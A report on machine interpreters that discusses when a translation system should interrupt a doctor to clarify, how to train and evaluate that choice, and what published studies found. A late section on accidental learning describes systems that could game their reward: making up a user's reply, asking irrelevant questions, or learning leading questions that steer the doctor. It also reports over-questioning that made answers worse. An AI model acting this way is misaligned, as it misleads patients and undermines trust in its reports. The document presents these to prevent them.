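For dangerous errors the result was the opposite. When a sentence prescribing two antibiotics, with doses, was seriously mistranslated into Chinese, 94 percent of physicians who saw a back-translation rejected the translation, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the quality estimate. Neither method worked well for a faulty translation of a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, which only 31 percent rejected with a back-translation and 23 percent with an estimate. The physicians had more confidence in the quality estimates (2.6 out of 5) than in the back-translations (1.6),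 although they caught fewer dangerous errors with the estimates.

In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat compared back-translation with newer aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated COVID-19 information was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor. Half of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would have been right half the time.

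| Aid | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Highlights were the only aid that brought no significant improvement, which is unsurprising when people can't read the highlighted words. The table of questions and answers did best. A language model wrote questions about the English text, then answered each one twice, from the original and from the back-translation. For the dose, the table might show "How many milligrams?" with "fifteen" in one column and "fifty" in the other. A doctor could see the mismatch at a glance, but if the machine took the first answer from its own faulty transcript, both columns would show "fifty" and the doctor would have to notice that both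 were wrong.

Participants in these studies worked with written text and could stop to think, whereas a live interpreter has to fit the check into a conversation. Ji, Bouillon and Seligman (2023), in *Speech and Translation Technologies*, describe a system for clinics with a "Proceed with Caution" mode, in which a staff member approved the back-translation before the patient got the message. They suggest that staff could hear such checks through earbuds, because playing them aloud would probably confuse patients. They accept that checking takes time and attention, and the system also had a "Full Speed Ahead" mode that skipped it.

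A machine interpreter could pause only when it was unsure of a sentence. The doctor would hear "fifty milligrams" in the earpiece and could answer "no, fifteen" before the mother heard anything. This is the best of the quiet options for the dose, but it works because it is still a question to the speaker. If the machine treated silence as approval, it would miss the error whenever the doctor was not listening.

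### Correcting the translation later

Of these options, only a correction can give the mother the right number without anyone asking, but the machine needs new evidence to make one. If the doctor later mentions "three of the five-milligram tablets", the machine can say, "Correction from the interpreter: fifteen milligrams, not fifty." If the doctor never mentions the dose again, the mistake goes uncorrected.

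Captions are easy to correct, but the corrections are tiring to follow. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019) measures these changes by counting how much text a system must delete from the end of a caption to produce the next version. To change *cincuenta* to *quince* in "Dele cincuenta miligramos al día" ("Give him fifty milligrams a day"), the system would delete the last four words and write three of them again. Frequent changes irritate and distract readers, so the video-meeting system in *MeetDot* (2021) tries to keep each new translation close to the previous one.

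Faster captions may also be least helpful to people who don't know the speaker's language, who depend on captions most. *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022) compared subtitles that appeared at once and kept changing with subtitles that appeared late but never changed. Viewers who knew German, the speaker's language, understood more with the changing subtitles. Viewers who didn't know German scored 30 percent with changing subtitles and 34 percent with stable ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

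Silently changing a dose on the screen is dangerous because the mother may already have written down the first number. The machine should announce the correction and state which number it replaces.

### Bringing in a human interpreter

A transfer to a human interpreter still interrupts the conversation, since everyone waits while the interpreter joins. No Barrier, which sells AI medical interpreting, warns that if the conversation's history does not transfer too, the patient may have to repeat clinical information. The machine should therefore pass on the recent transcript, the doubtful sentence and its recording. The interpreter may then make out "fifteen" in the recording without asking the doctor.

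Transfers make more sense when the machine's own question or its understanding of the answer may be unreliable, as might happen in a language it handles badly or after several failed repairs. Clinics can also avoid some transfers by choosing the right interpreter beforehand. According to the California Health Care Foundation (2026), early users of AI language tools are keeping to lower-risk work, such as pre-visit instructions and routine administrative conversations. The foundation says that pilots at three California organizations point to possible efficiency gains when staff oversee the tools in a structured way.

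### Warn the listener or ask the speaker?

The case for warnings is that they keep the conversation moving and let listeners decide whether to stop and check. A machine that interrupts the doctor makes that decision for the mother, who may already know that her son took fifteen milligrams last time, or may not care about the part in doubt.

But if the listener doesn't know the dose, she can't work it out from "The number was unclear. It was fifteen or fifty." She has to ask the doctor, and the machine has to translate both her question and the answer. This takes longer than an interruption to get the same information, and it only works if she is willing to question a doctor.

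In the earlier dose example, a wrong dose counts as a loss of 200, and asking the doctor adds a loss of 2 but fixes 80 percent of errors. Suppose that a warning adds 1, half of all mothers respond by asking, and their longer exchange adds another 3. With a 40 percent chance that the dose is wrong, the expected loss is 80 if the machine just gives its translation, 50.5 if it warns the mother, and 18 if it asks the doctor. Even if every mother asked, the expected loss from warning would be 20, slightly worse than asking the doctor directly. These figures leave out mothers who would check with a pharmacist instead. Including them would make warnings look somewhat better.

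Warnings do better when interrupting the speaker is very disruptive and the doubt is small. If talking over the doctor counts as a loss of 20 and the chance of error is 5 percent, the expected loss is 22 for interrupting to ask, 10 for translating without a warning, and 8.5 for warning the listener. This assumes the mother saves her question for a pause. In a two-person conversation, the machine could usually wait for the pause and ask the question itself.

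At a conference, a warning often has to replace the interruption. Suppose a speaker tells 300 people how much sales rose, and the machine can't tell whether the figure was 15% or 50%. Stopping the talk would delay everyone for a figure that many of them don't need. A caption reading "15% or 50%?" lets those who do need it look at the slides or ask afterward. Human interpreters similarly tell an audience when they have missed a figure. The warnings have to be rare, because people soon ignore frequent ones. The machine could also send any passages that remain uncertain to the session's chair, who could raise them at question time. If the audience is about to vote on a budget that depends on the figure, the chair should ask before the vote.

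In the emergency room, a warning is mainly useful when the machine can't get a clear answer from the doctor. The doctor may have left, or the second answer may be as unclear as the first. The machine should then tell the mother not to give the medicine until a nurse or pharmacist has confirmed the dose. If it says only "fifteen or fifty", she may pick one.

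## How could a system be trained to interrupt well?

Translation systems learn from examples that pair a sentence with its translation. Almost none pair a sentence with a question to the speaker, so a system trained on them will translate whatever it hears. Adding noise to the recordings does not by itself teach the system to ask. If the noise of a cart drowns out "fifteen" but the example still gives the Spanish *quince* as the right output, the system learns to say the most likely number.

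Recordings of human interpreters include questions the interpreters asked, but they are scarce and often confidential. Imitating good examples may not be enough either. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a small language model to imitate conversations that included clarifying questions. The model got better at answering, but in tests it never asked a question, no matter how ambiguous the request was.

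Developers have tried several approaches to this problem, from hand-written rules to reward systems. Nearly all the recent tests used typed questions to a chatbot, with no noise and no third person waiting, so they are only a rough guide to what would work for an interpreter.

### Rules and instructions

BBN's engineers wrote their interpreter's policy by hand, and one version had nine scripts for different kinds of problem. Rules like these need no training examples, and a hospital can read them to find out what the system will do. But each rule covers only a problem that somebody foresaw, and the phrase "comfort measures only" would probably not have triggered any of the nine scripts.

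Developers can give a language model its rules in plain English. Fantinuoli's sample instruction tells the interpreter to paraphrase, hedge or leave words out when the speech recognizer's confidence is below 0.75 or the estimated translation quality is below 0.6. Fantinuoli calls this a proof of concept and says that developers would have to adjust the thresholds for each setting. They would need to change more than the thresholds, because with 60 percent confidence in "fifteen", an interpreter following the rule would tell the mother a vague dose or leave it out. The instruction tells the system to use simpler language with patients, but it handles uncertainty about a dose the same way as uncertainty about a greeting.

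A language model can also try to resolve a doubt by itself. Naik, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, had a model label each question as incomplete, ambiguous or normal, and rewrite it if necessary before answering. This shortened conversations and improved the answers, though it sometimes added delay and did not help when the question already had enough context. An interpreter could similarly use the preceding sentences to settle the meaning of "discharge". The method is risky for doses. If a doctor mistakenly says "fifty" milligrams for a child, the model may infer that fifteen is normal and translate the dose as *quince*, and then nobody will find out that the doctor misspoke.

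### Measuring the spread of meanings

A system can estimate how many different things the speaker might mean instead of relying on fixed rules. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced a method for this called Intent-Sim. The language model writes a clarifying question about the sentence, then answers it ten times, simulating the speaker with some randomness. A second program groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that meaning.

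The last step is to calculate the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 bits if all the answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", the model generated a question about what type of trunk the speaker meant. In 60 percent of its answers, the trunk was the back of a car, and in 40 percent it was a chest or suitcase. The entropy is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits, so this sentence would be a strong candidate for a clarifying question.

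Zhang and Choi wanted to separate doubts that the speaker can resolve from gaps in the model's knowledge. If a model hasn't learned the Spanish name of a drug, the doctor can't supply it, so asking wouldn't help.

Zhang and Choi tested translation on English sentences that could each have two French translations. Without context, GPT-3 chose the intended translation 50 percent of the time, which was inevitable because the test counted each sentence once for each meaning. With a clarifying question and its answer, GPT-3 was right 85.8 percent of the time. Four versions of Llama 2, a weaker model, did slightly worse with the answer than without it, which Zhang and Choi attribute to its limited training in languages other than English. In all these tests, the questions came from a model that had been given both French translations, so the results show how much a good answer can help, but not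 whether a model can work out what to ask.

The system was bad at choosing when to ask. Zhang and Choi let it ask about a fixed share of the sentences and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. When it could ask about 10, 20 or 30 percent of them, Intent-Sim achieved 13, 21 and 24 percent of the improvement, while random choice would achieve about 10, 20 and 30 percent. Zhang and Choi write in their abstract that the method doubles the gain over random choice when the system can ask about 10 percent of the sentences, but their translation results don't show this. The models they used are now years out of date, and current ones would surely produce more realistic answers to their own questions.

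Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes, and better models would not fix that. If "your cousin" is equally likely to be *primo* or *prima*, the entropy is 1 bit. The dose, at 60 to 40, has an entropy of 0.97 bits. A system that asked about the highest-entropy item first would therefore ask about the cousin's gender before the dose.

Entropy may be more useful for choosing between questions about the same doubt. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that calculates the entropy before and after each possible question, picks the question that reduces it most, and uses the result as a training example. Suppose the two meanings of "discharge" are 60 and 40 percent likely. A question that offers the doctor both meanings would reduce the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0, while "Could you repeat that?" would leave it unchanged. A developer could produce thousands of examples this way without waiting for human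 interpreters to ask the questions.

### Whose uncertainty should the system learn from?

*Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that a machine should be trained to ask when people would ask. The study used a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene in writing and another tries to reproduce it. First, people who faced the same gap in their instructions often behaved differently. In 2,274 cases, the first instruction mentioned an object without giving its size, and only about 6 percent of the replies asked about size. Second, the human players' questions had little to do with what the program playing the game was unsure of.

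Testoni and Fernández then let the program ask about size at different moments and compared how often it drew objects in the right size.

| When the program asked | Right size |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% |
| Where human players had asked about size | 77.3% |
| Where a model trained on human questions predicted one | 80.1% |
| When its own uncertainty was high (about 1 question per game) | 82.4% |
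| When its own uncertainty was at least moderate (about 3.5 per game) | 87.3% |

The most accurate version asked the most questions. A version that asked about one question per game still did better than the version trained on human questions, which asked up to 1.5 per game. The questions followed a template and the answers were always correct, but correct answers aren't guaranteed in a noisy hospital.

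The difference between people and machines is probably larger in interpreting. A human interpreter in the emergency room may hear "fifteen" clearly over the cart and then struggle with a drug name that the machine handles easily. Recordings of interpreters could still teach a machine how to word and announce its questions, but to learn when to ask, it needs examples based on its own mistakes. A developer could run the machine on recorded consultations that already have reliable translations, mark the errors that matter, and label those that an answer from the speaker would have fixed.

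### Rewarding a question for what follows

The value of a question depends on what happens after it. Judged alone, it looks worse than a translation because it takes time and tells the listener nothing. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method in which people judge a question by comparing the answer it eventually leads to with the answer they had in mind. If asking and answering directly lead to equally good results, the method favors the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

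In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions in many practice conversations, gets a score for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high scores. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that a model trained this way to ask questions succeeded 80 percent more often than the same model before training, and about 5 percent more often than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.0.

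Li and colleagues found that a score for the whole conversation may not be enough to teach a system to ask questions. They gave their model questions about financial tables, such as one about a loss in an unspecified year. They then tried two additions to the score. The first rewards a clarifying question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. "Could you provide more context?" earned little because the user just restated the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" got the year. The second gives a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one.

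| What the score included | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| Plus usefulness of the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| Plus bonus or penalty for when it asked | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

When trained only on the final answer, the model hardly ever asked questions. Training on the complete score worked much better but still led to many needless questions. Only 16 percent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. At the rates in the last row, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous requests in every 1,000 and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61 percent of its questions would be unnecessary.

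Without the bonus and penalty, the model's questions also failed about twice as often. In one common failure, it wrote a question and then made up the user's reply. An interpreter that did this would be worse than one that never asked, because it would invent the doctor's confirmation of a dose.

The method of scoring can also make a system stop asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping game in which a customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?" and the system must identify the jacket. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two possible jackets, guessing earns 0 points on average, while one useful question followed by the right answer earns 0.9. An untrained model asked questions in 51.9 percent of the clear cases but only 26.1 percent of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.486 on average,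 compared with 0.584 for never asking.

Imitating perfect play raised the score to 0.938. But imitation treats a needless question and a wrong answer as equally serious mistakes, which is a drawback for interpreting. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also tried GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useless question in a successful conversation gets as much credit as a useful one. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations and ended up answering after one question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or more.

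Their own design scored 0.940. It uses one model, which training leaves unchanged, to write both a question and an answer at each turn, and a small added program that learns only to choose between them. This would suit an interpreter, because a developer could train the chooser without risking worse translations. But the game was easy. The system got a list of the possible jackets, which showed at once whether there was any doubt, and the customer always answered exactly. In over 99 percent of cases, the chooser asked as long as more than one jacket was left. An interpreter that followed that rule would ask for clarification every time someone mentioned a cousin.

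### One interpreter for several settings

An interpreter should ask more readily in a hospital than at dinner. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to adjust to such differences. Each request comes with two numbers, a penalty for each question and a penalty for each word in the answer. The model's score is its accuracy out of 100 minus these penalties, so asking raises the expected score only if the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for a question. When that penalty rose from 0 to 2 to 20 points, the share of conversations with a question fell from 54.8 to 42.7 to 18.3 percent. The model also adapted sensibly to penalties that were not used in training.

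Stating the same three penalties for asking in an instruction, without extra training, worked much less well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose, in 23.6, 34.2 and 49.6 percent of conversations. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, dropping from 33.9 to 22.4 percent, and newer models may do better still. But a developer who tells a model that interruptions carry a penalty should check that it then interrupts less. Even the trained model was less reliable in individual cases than the totals suggest. When the penalty rose from 0 to 20, only about half of its switches between asking and not asking were correct.

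Berant and colleagues also had to keep the model from learning from lucky guesses. If a machine guesses "fifteen" in the emergency room, it will be right six times in ten. Those correct guesses will outscore every conversation in which it asked, because asking a question lowers the score. A system trained on its best individual conversations would therefore learn to guess. Berant and colleagues avoided this by averaging the score of each course of action over all the things the user might have meant.

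### When asking more makes things worse

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a November 2026 study by Microsoft researchers, shows what can happen when a system asks too readily. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several strategies for handling ambiguous requests, all using GPT-5.4. The "None" strategy gives the model no advice about ambiguity. "Clrf" tells it that the requests are ambiguous, and that it must clarify every ambiguity before it answers and not make assumptions. The results on a set of general-knowledge questions were as follows.

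| | None | Clrf |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63.5% | 59.8% |
| Average turns | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted count) | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The instruction to clarify everything cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but it made conversations more than twice as long and answers slightly worse. The model kept splitting ambiguities into smaller ones after the user had resolved them, or asked the user to confirm what it had understood. Accuracy also fell in writing database queries, from 66.2 to 61.7 percent. In drawing charts, where there was less to ask about, accuracy was marginally higher with the instruction (70.1 against 69.5 percent).

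This comparison favors guessing more than an interpreter's situation would. The simulated user knew the requirements for a right answer and corrected any wrong assumption, so the model could guess and try again. A mother who hears *cincuenta* doesn't know it is wrong. The study is good evidence that "always clarify" is a bad instruction, but it does not show that a machine interpreter should guess.

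Dutta and colleagues also tested a version of Intent-Sim, which scored 62.0 percent on the general-knowledge questions, no better than giving no advice. They then used recurring mistakes from 600 conversations to write instructions for the model to ask all its questions at once, accept each answer as final, and ask only if the answer would change the result. With these instructions, accuracy was 64.7 percent in 2.1 turns, and 39.5 percent of conversations had no wrong assumptions or bad questions, up from 31.8 percent.

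Most of the list would suit an interpreter, except for the ban on asking "just to confirm". Unlike a system that reads typed answers, an interpreter can mishear a reply, so it should read a dose back to check.

### A reward for an interpreter

A developer who wants to use reinforcement learning has to put the goals of an interpreter into a single score. One simple version adds up three kinds of loss:

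loss = *E* + *a* × *Q* + *b* × *T*

*E* is the total harm from errors that reach the listener, *Q* is the number of questions, and *T* is the time lost in seconds. The reward is the negative of the loss, so the system learns to keep the loss low. *E* has to include omissions, or the system could avoid errors by leaving out a number and telling the mother only to "give him the medicine".

The weights follow from the rule for when an interruption is worth making. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1. A question that takes ten seconds then adds 2 to the loss, as in the earlier examples. Imagine a conversation with one dose, which the machine has a 40 percent chance of getting wrong, and 50 routine sentences, each with a 5 percent chance of an error. Asking fixes 80 percent of errors. The table shows the average loss for three policies under different weights, with the best policy for each in bold.

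| Weights | Never ask | Ask only about the dose | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose 200, other errors 3, question 2 | 87.5 | **25.5** | 119.5 |
| Every error 3, question 2 | **8.7** | 9.7 | 103.7 |
| Wrong dose 200, other errors 3, question 0.1 | 87.5 | 23.6 | **22.6** |

In the second row, the developer counts all errors equally, as an ordinary translation score more or less does, and the system learns never to ask, even about the dose. In the third row, the developer gives questions almost no penalty, and the best policy is to interrupt after every sentence. That mistake is easy to make with simulated speakers, because they never get impatient. The developer may also miss it in the score, since always asking beats the sensible policy by only one point.

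A system also needs enough practice with the rare cases that matter. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, only 162 of 11,082 training conversations needed exactly three questions, so they created thousands more from real examples. A developer could do the same for an interpreter by mixing hospital noise into recordings in which a doctor gives a dose. The developer knows the correct dose, so a program can play the doctor and answer the interpreter's questions about it.

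Extra examples can make the system overestimate how common trouble is. If half the doses in training are inaudible, it may interrupt about doses it heard clearly. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used their artificial conversations only for the imitation stage and returned to real ones for reinforcement learning, which seems a sensible precaution here too.

### What a system may learn by accident

A developer could replace the formula with ratings from people, who can notice problems such as an awkward moment to interrupt. But raters may mistake smooth delivery for accuracy. Fantinuoli cites research in which pace, pauses and intonation affected how accurate listeners thought an interpretation was, regardless of its content. A rater who hears only the Spanish will probably prefer an interpreter that says *cincuenta* fluently to one that stops to ask the doctor about the number. Training on such ratings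 would teach the system to guess without flagging its uncertainty. Raters should therefore also see what the doctor meant and what the mother understood, and judge the conversation after it is over.

Simulated speakers cause a different problem because they tend to answer too well. In Li and colleagues' training, the user was a language model that knew the true meaning of each request and cooperated fully. A real doctor's answers may be harder to hear or less careful. If the simulated doctor's answers always fix the error but a real doctor's do so only half the time, the system will often ask when a question isn't worthwhile. If an error in an appointment time counts as a loss of 20 and a question as a loss of 2, the system would ask whenever the chance of error was above 10 percent, but it should ask only above 20 percent.

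Simulated users can also reveal too much or make things up. Dutta and colleagues compared an ordinary simulated user with one that could reveal only a fixed list of facts, and only when the model asked about them or got them wrong. When the small model Phi-4 played the ordinary user, it made false or unrelated statements in 11 percent of conversations, and GPT-5.4's accuracy was 45.4 percent, compared with 63.2 percent when GPT-5 played the user. With the restricted user, accuracy was about 62 percent whichever model played it. A restricted simulated doctor would make training more consistent, but the developer would have to add realistic bad answers deliberately.

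Rewarding a question for the information it brings out has a loophole too. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a question earns a reward if the reply contains something the assistant did not already know. That makes sense for an assistant helping to write a document, but an interpreter could earn the same reward by asking the doctor what color the tablets are. An interpreter's questions should earn a reward only if they help it convey what the doctor has already said.

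The most worrying possibility is that a system learns to steer the speaker. A doctor may say yes when the machine asks them to confirm a wrong number. If that answer is scored as a success, the machine will learn to ask leading questions, because they get quick agreement. It might also learn to ask for simpler wording whenever a sentence is hard to translate. The translation score would go up, but the doctor's meaning could shift, as the speaker's did in BBN's "subsist" example.

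To prevent this in training, the developer can fix what the simulated doctor means before the conversation starts and score the final Spanish against that meaning, regardless of what the doctor agrees to. The simulated doctor should also occasionally agree to a wrong number, so that leading questions sometimes fail. The developer can't learn from a simulation how often real doctors do this, and would have to record real people answering the machine's questions and use those recordings in the next round of training.

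## How should an interruption policy be evaluated?

The usual way to test a translation system is to grade its translation of each sentence. This method counts a machine interpreter that stops to ask about a dose as having failed to translate the sentence, so a policy of never asking usually scores best.

### Why translation scores don't work

Professional raters often grade translations by marking errors and adding up penalties. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme developed at Google in which most minor errors add 1 point and major errors add 5. A segment too garbled for the rater to pick out individual errors gets 25. In the emergency room, a guess of "fifteen" has a 40 percent chance of being a major error, so its expected penalty is 2 points. If the machine says "I'm asking the doctor" instead, a strict rater could give the segment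 25 points, and even a lenient one who marked a single major omission would give it 5, so guessing has the lower expected penalty in both cases.

Freitag and colleagues built the scheme for news articles, which can be translated without asking anyone a question. They also dropped a "critical" level above major errors, because what counts as critical often depends on the context. As a result, the scheme penalizes a wrong dose no more than a major error about the weather.

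Automatic scores have similar problems. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had language models play a negotiation game in which some players wrote in English and others in German, French or Arabic. Translation programs translated the messages between the two groups. In games where the translations contained more added phrases such as "here is the translation", an automatic quality score was much lower (a correlation of −0.93), but failed moves were barely more common (0.03). When a program turned "disarmament" into "armament", the score barely changed (0.08), but the players clashed more often (0.34).

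These correlations come from 75 games with only five translation programs. The weakest program may have added most of the phrases, which would exaggerate the first figure. Still, "This is the interpreter" is the same kind of added phrase, so under a score like this, an interpreter could lose points for a useful announcement but not for a reversed meaning.

Fantinuoli considers testing whether people achieve their goals the most direct method, but notes that such tests are expensive and hard to standardize. Fantinuoli also suggests measuring how often people have to repair the conversation, and testing consecutive and simultaneous interpreting separately. If the interpreter asks questions, a developer would have to count those questions separately from the repairs that people start, because more questions could be a good sign if they lead to fewer repairs.

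### Measuring a policy on ten turns

The table shows ten things a doctor says to the mother, sorted by the machine's uncertainty about each. All four errors are serious. A good system would make far fewer errors, but a high error rate keeps the example short.

| What the doctor says | Machine's doubt | Its best guess | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give him fifteen milligrams." | 40% | Wrong | Fixes the error |
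| The name of the drug | 35% | Wrong | The machine mishears it again |
| "He weighs twenty kilos." | 30% | Right | None |
| "Come back if the discharge turns yellow." | 20% | Wrong | Fixes the error |
| "I'll see him on Monday at four." | 15% | Right | None |
| Three routine remarks | 5–10% | Right | None |
| "Don't give it with ibuprofen." | 2% | Wrong ("don't" is missing) | Fixes the error |
| "Any questions?" | 1% | Right | None |

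A developer can now compare policies that ask at different levels of doubt. Each question adds two turns and, in this example, ten seconds.

| | Never ask | Ask above 25% | Ask above 12% | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Serious errors caught before delivery | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Questions that were needed | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| Needed questions that fixed the error | – | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
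| Coverage (turns translated without asking) | 100% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Errors among those turns | 40% | 29% | 20% | – |
| Serious errors that reach the mother | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Added time | 0 | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | 100 seconds |

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but makes more of the questions needless, so neither figure alone is enough to judge a policy. The coverage and error rows, the usual measures for selective prediction, don't show whether a question led to a correction. For example, the machine asks about the wrong drug name at both thresholds, but the mother still hears the wrong name. For the missing "don't", a better detector would help more than a lower threshold. To catch that error with the current detector, the machine would have to ask about anything with at least 2 percent doubt, which means nine questions in ten turns.

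The last measure is whether the speakers reached their goal. Suppose the mother needs to give the right dose, avoid ibuprofen and recognize an infection. The wrong drug name does no harm, because the right one is on the bottle. Only the policy that always asks succeeds, and only if the doctor is still paying attention by the tenth question. Both threshold policies fail because they don't get the ibuprofen warning across. This measure is closest to what a hospital cares about, but it gives only one yes-or-no result per conversation and doesn't show what went wrong. The other measures can show whether the machine missed the error, asked a bad question or misheard the answer.

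Researchers can tell which questions were needed only if they know what the machine would have said without asking, so it should save its best guess every time it asks a question. Bilingual judges can then rate all the guesses without knowing which ones led to questions.

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these measures for a spoken assistant that asks users to repeat words obscured by noise and to explain or spell words it doesn't know. The researchers measured how many recognition errors the assistant caught and how many correct words it flagged. Its questions cut word errors by up to 31 percent and improved its task performance by up to 19 percent.

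However, the answers came from a language model that knew what the user meant. In the main experiments, a speech synthesizer read them in one clear voice, even when the original speaker had a strong accent. Answers from real users would probably fix fewer errors.

### Checklists and simulated speakers

Haznitrama and Oh's checklists are one way to score what a conversation achieves. Each line of dialogue has yes-or-no criteria in three layers: meaning, intent and social fit. A translation's score is the share of criteria it meets. All ten systems in the study scored lower on intent than on meaning, and lowest on social fit.

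A separate checklist covers the whole conversation, including whether it was consistent and whether the speakers achieved their purpose. Every system scored lower on this checklist than on individual turns.

A language model judges the answers, and Haznitrama and Oh tested three models for this role. One test reversed the criteria so that the right answer changed from yes to no. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6 to 38.6 percent, apparently because it tends to answer yes. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they chose, fell only 6.1 points, and it detected about 81 percent of the errors they planted. But it scored translations up to 18.8 points lower than human annotators did in three of the four languages. A developer could use such a judge to compare two policies in the same language, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a policy meets a fixed pass mark.

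Scoring interruptions this way would require an interpreter that can ask questions and simulated speakers that can answer them. Replaying a fixed conversation, the simplest version of the test, would not work because the script contains no answer to an unexpected question. The judge would have to score what the listener knows after the question and answer, and check that the interpreter told the other person what it was doing.

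The criteria would also need different weights. If all 16 items on a typical checklist counted equally, a translation that got only the dose wrong would still score 94 percent. Before trusting the judge, researchers should add needless questions to some transcripts and remove necessary ones from others to test whether it detects the changes.

The larger limitation is that the simulated conversations happen entirely in text, without background noise, delays, or overlapping speech. Developers could add noisy recordings and a clock, but a simulated doctor still wouldn't lose their train of thought when interrupted. The method could weed out bad policies with little effort, but it can't show whether people are better off with an interpreter that interrupts.

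### Asking the users

In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had 174 English speakers read out messages of 40 to 60 words about health or everyday matters, such as a pharmacy request or a hotel check-in. One of four systems translated each message into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker who saw only the translation answered up to ten questions about it, such as what medicine the person was taking. A bilingual checker marked the answers and gave the translation an overall score.

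The English speakers, who couldn't read Portuguese, then rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it, and whether they would use it in real life. They rated it once without help and again after seeing the answers and the checker's score. Attanasio and colleagues averaged the three final ratings into a usability score from 1 to 5.

The share of questions that the Portuguese speaker answered correctly had a correlation of 0.63 with usability, compared with 0.56 for the checker's overall score and 0.42 to 0.49 for the standard automatic metrics. The gap was wider among the best translations, because the automatic metrics hardly distinguished the ones people found usable from the rest.

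The English speakers had seen the answers before they gave their final ratings, which must explain part of the link. But they had also seen the checker's score, and it predicted their ratings less well. Questions about key facts have another advantage for evaluating an interpreter, because they test whether the mother knows the dose, whether or not the machine had to ask the doctor. *AskQE (2025)* describes a program that writes and answers such questions itself to find critical translation errors, which could make the test cheaper.

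However, a good average isn't enough for a clinic. Among translations with a usability score of at least 4, people answered about 91 percent of the questions correctly, but a translation has still failed if one of the questions they got wrong was about the dose.

OUVIA would also need changes before it could score interruptions. Messages go in only one direction, so the Portuguese speaker can't ask what the sender meant. The senders read clean text in quiet rooms, which gives a machine few reasons to ask for clarification. They also gave their ratings an average of six days after the recording, whereas people should rate how annoying a question was within minutes.

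### A trial with live pairs

A trial could settle the matter by having people who share no language talk through a working machine interpreter and answer questions about key facts. The same translation system would run under every policy, so that only the interruptions differ. Under one policy it would never ask, under another it would check every turn with the speaker, and under a third it would ask only when its estimates of doubt and harm justify a question. Under a fourth, it should ask as often as under the third but at random moments, to test whether choosing when to ask makes the questions more helpful.

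Each pair would use every policy, with a new scenario each time, and the order of the policies would vary from pair to pair. A separate group of pairs would first try the scenarios to establish which are difficult, avoiding the main flaw in the 2015 BOLT analysis.

Part of the trial would use planted errors. The doctor would read the correct dose from a card while an assistant plays a burst of noise over it. Other bursts should cover harmless remarks, so that a machine gets no credit for asking whenever it hears noise. Some cards should contain phrases that are easy to hear but vague, such as "comfort measures only".

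The other part would be natural conversation, because planted noise tests only one kind of mistake. *Machine interpreting competitiveness (2026)* compares human and machine interpreters working between English and Chinese. The gap was much wider in an unscripted interview than in a formal speech. In the interview, the four best human versions had error scores of 1.6 to 4.4, while the three best machines scored 14.4 to 15.6. Mishearings caused most of the weaker machines' major errors, but the stronger machines seemed to have more trouble following meaning from one sentence to the next.

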